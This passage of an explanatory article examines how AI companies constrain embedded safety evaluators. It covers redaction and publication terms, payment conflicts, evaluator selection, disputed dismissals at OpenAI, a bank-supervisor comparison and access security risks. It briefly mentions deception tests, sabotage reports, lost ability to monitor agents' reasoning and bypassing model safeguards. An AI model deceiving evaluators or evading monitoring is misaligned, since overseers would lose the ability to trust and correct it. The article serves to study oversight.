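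Neither reply is a full denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and a right to redact evidence can come close to control over a finding. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. In METR's November review of Anthropic's research speed, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

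The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch embedded teams at work, which would discourage employees from speaking frankly. By contrast, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Another rule under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at once.

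### The publication terms so far

The terms that followed differ widely. CNA describes the terms at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes or summarises OpenAI's November agreements. The terms of METR and Redwood Research's summer pilot at OpenAI come from Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Evaluator and company | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
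|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined redactions, with no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The whole report, because publication needs approval | Not reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
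| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about models used only inside the company | Not reported |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing about individual redactions |

The summer pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a summary for the public. The two nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future, and Apollo's terms are better in that respect. METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the five, although much depends on how the contract defines a narrow redaction.

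The limit on Transluce is a serious one, because models that are never released are a main reason for embedding evaluators at all.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that OpenAI retrained a release candidate after its last deception test. Apollo would have to find a training record that proves this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule is defensible because the engineer may be mistaken, and a careful investigator would want corroboration anyway. But OpenAI would decide whether to confirm a claim that embarrasses it. If it declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know what was left out.

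### Staying on good terms

An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a report even if no contract requires it. When METR and Redwood investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They also stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

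This is unusually frank, and it is the best evidence so far that dependence on a company's goodwill affects what the public reads. It doesn't show that any conclusion changed. The researchers also had reason to be careful with OpenAI while they worked, because they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

Outside evaluators have the same problem. METR warned in 2026 that readers shouldn't treat its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI could legally block some of its conclusions. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had earlier given a similar warning about METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude. METR did that work under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that the findings would influence the release. METR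 can now publish much more, but it still needs the developer's permission for some of it. Anthropic could review and edit the public summary of METR's Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, though METR approved the final text.

Developers also control how much time evaluators get. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses poor terms, the developer can release the model anyway.

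Moving evaluators back outside the company would not make them independent. They would know less that the company could call secret, but they would also be less able to notice when the company leaves something out.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say between reports. METR has six confidentiality levels, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and restricts information about each model to the researchers directly involved. Under its policy, staff are not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Developers would be unlikely to trust a group without such rules. But a researcher who has seen something worrying can't hint at it in an interview, so the right to publish an official report matters more.

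### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluation work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and NPR reports that Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses.

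The evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Accenture, which sells Anthropic's products, appears to fail this condition because a damning report from Faculty could make those products harder to sell. Nobody has shown that these sales have influenced Faculty's work, which was at an early stage in October. But the two companies' press releases on the arrangement didn't address the conflict, and Anthropic didn't answer NPR's questions about it.

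METR refuses payment from developers for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could survive losing a partnership with a developer.

METR acknowledges that getting free computing from AI companies and working with their unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems, told NPR that experts with the necessary knowledge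 will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. Developers tend to use the same outside evaluators, and in some cases fund them. Most of the known funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so an evaluator that offends one funder may have few alternatives.

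A company can bias the results by choosing the evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five groups use different tests and would estimate that a model breaks its instructions in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of tasks. A company that knows their past work can invite the group whose methods usually give the lowest figure. That group would report 2%, half the average of the five estimates.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have chosen the most lenient assessors. METR publicly judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating, and Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's four assessors credible. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying one of the four, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. It is awkward for a company to be assessed by a group it might buy, even if that group turned down the deal.

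### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI cited their contact with outside evaluators when it dismissed them. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI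 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

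OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company telling the *Wall Street Journal* that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

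Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI hasn't described the misconduct in enough detail for anyone to check, and METR declined to comment. A company may legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, and it may be unable to explain the case fully without revealing them.

Whoever is right, other employees may be affected in much the same way. The three say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an unapproved employee, anyone who remembers October will think carefully before approaching its team. Apollo would then hear less about late changes to a model, even if nobody cut anything from its report.

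### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The two jobs look alike day to day, but American bank supervisors have legal powers. They can examine a bank's records without its managers' consent, order it to change its practices, fine it, and in serious cases remove the people who run it. An embedded evaluator at an AI company works under a contract. The company chooses the evaluator, negotiates the scope of the work, and can decline to renew the contract.

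National banks pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, just as Anthropic pays for Faculty's work. But the law requires the fee, so a bank can't withhold it to punish a harsh examiner. Payment by the company is therefore much less of a problem when the company can't choose whether to pay or whom.

Embedded evaluators need more freedom to publish than bank examiners have. Examiners' reports are generally confidential, which does limited harm because the regulator can act on a secret finding. An embedded evaluator can't order the company to change anything, so its main power is publicity. A redaction that would matter little to a bank examiner could therefore leave an AI evaluator with no way to make the company respond.

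Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. American law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. The rule is meant to reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, which AI evaluators also face. A similar rule would be easy to write into their contracts.

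### The security risks of letting evaluators in

Trade secrets aren't a company's only legitimate worry. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to list the security risks of evaluators' access. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. Their seven categories are:

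- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromise of the evaluator's credentials
- access that persists when it should have ended

Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The paper gives an indicative severity for each combination of category and type of access, with six types ranging from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. It then assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. This breakdown is more useful than a general warning about security, because a company that refuses a particular kind of access would have to say which risk it fears and why no measure would reduce it.

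Two of the paper's security principles are hard to reconcile with embedding evaluators in a company. One is that access should have a time limit, whereas Amodei promised ongoing access. Companies could do both by letting access expire every few months unless both sides renew it, but each renewal would let the company drop a troublesome evaluator. The other is that people should see only what they need to know, but an evaluator looking for a problem the company hasn't noticed can't say in advance which records it needs.

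METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key to a developer's publicly available models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that they used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. In the other, hackers began a sustained campaign against METR in early May and probed its public systems. METR found no evidence that the attackers obtained sensitive information in either incident. It later tightened its rules on keeping credentials on equipment it doesn't control.

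These incidents justify strict security, but not company control over evaluators' conclusions. An evaluator can work on a company laptop that never leaves the building, as METR and Redwood did in the summer, and still decide what goes in its report. But the same arrangements let the company watch the work. If staff accompany evaluators everywhere and the company can read the evaluators' devices, it will know which employee they are talking to and which weakness they have found before they write anything.

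### Terms and laws that could settle the dispute

Contracts could remove much of the suspicion about redactions. A developer and an evaluator could agree beforehand that the developer may redact training recipes and network designs, but not test results, incidents or the date of the final choice of model. The evaluator could then state in each report whether redactions affected the conclusions. METR did this in its assessment of four developers, stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted original and judged Anthropic's redactions on criteria that included their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons.

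An evaluator could also file its draft with a neutral body before the developer reads it. That body could compare the draft with the published version, decide disputes over redactions, and report how often findings became milder. Critics would have less reason to distrust embedded evaluators if almost nothing but technical detail changed across 30 reports. The companies' assurances about independence would be hard to believe if warnings regularly disappeared or softened after the developer's review. The comparison would miss anything that evaluators left out of the first draft to avoid trouble.

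If a common fund paid evaluators, they could criticise a company without losing their fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool money for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members and providing the first capital. But the Forum is an industry body. If it also chose the evaluators, they would depend on the industry as a whole, so someone outside the industry would have to assign them.

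Even with contracts and funds, the company can decide whether to take part. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. The White House Accord promises independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it. A law modelled on bank supervision would give evaluators a right of access that the company can't end, have a public body appoint them, and require the unredacted report to go to a regulator with power to act on it. It would also have to protect employees who speak to evaluators in good faith, and let someone outside the company decide whether a dismissal was really about leaked secrets.
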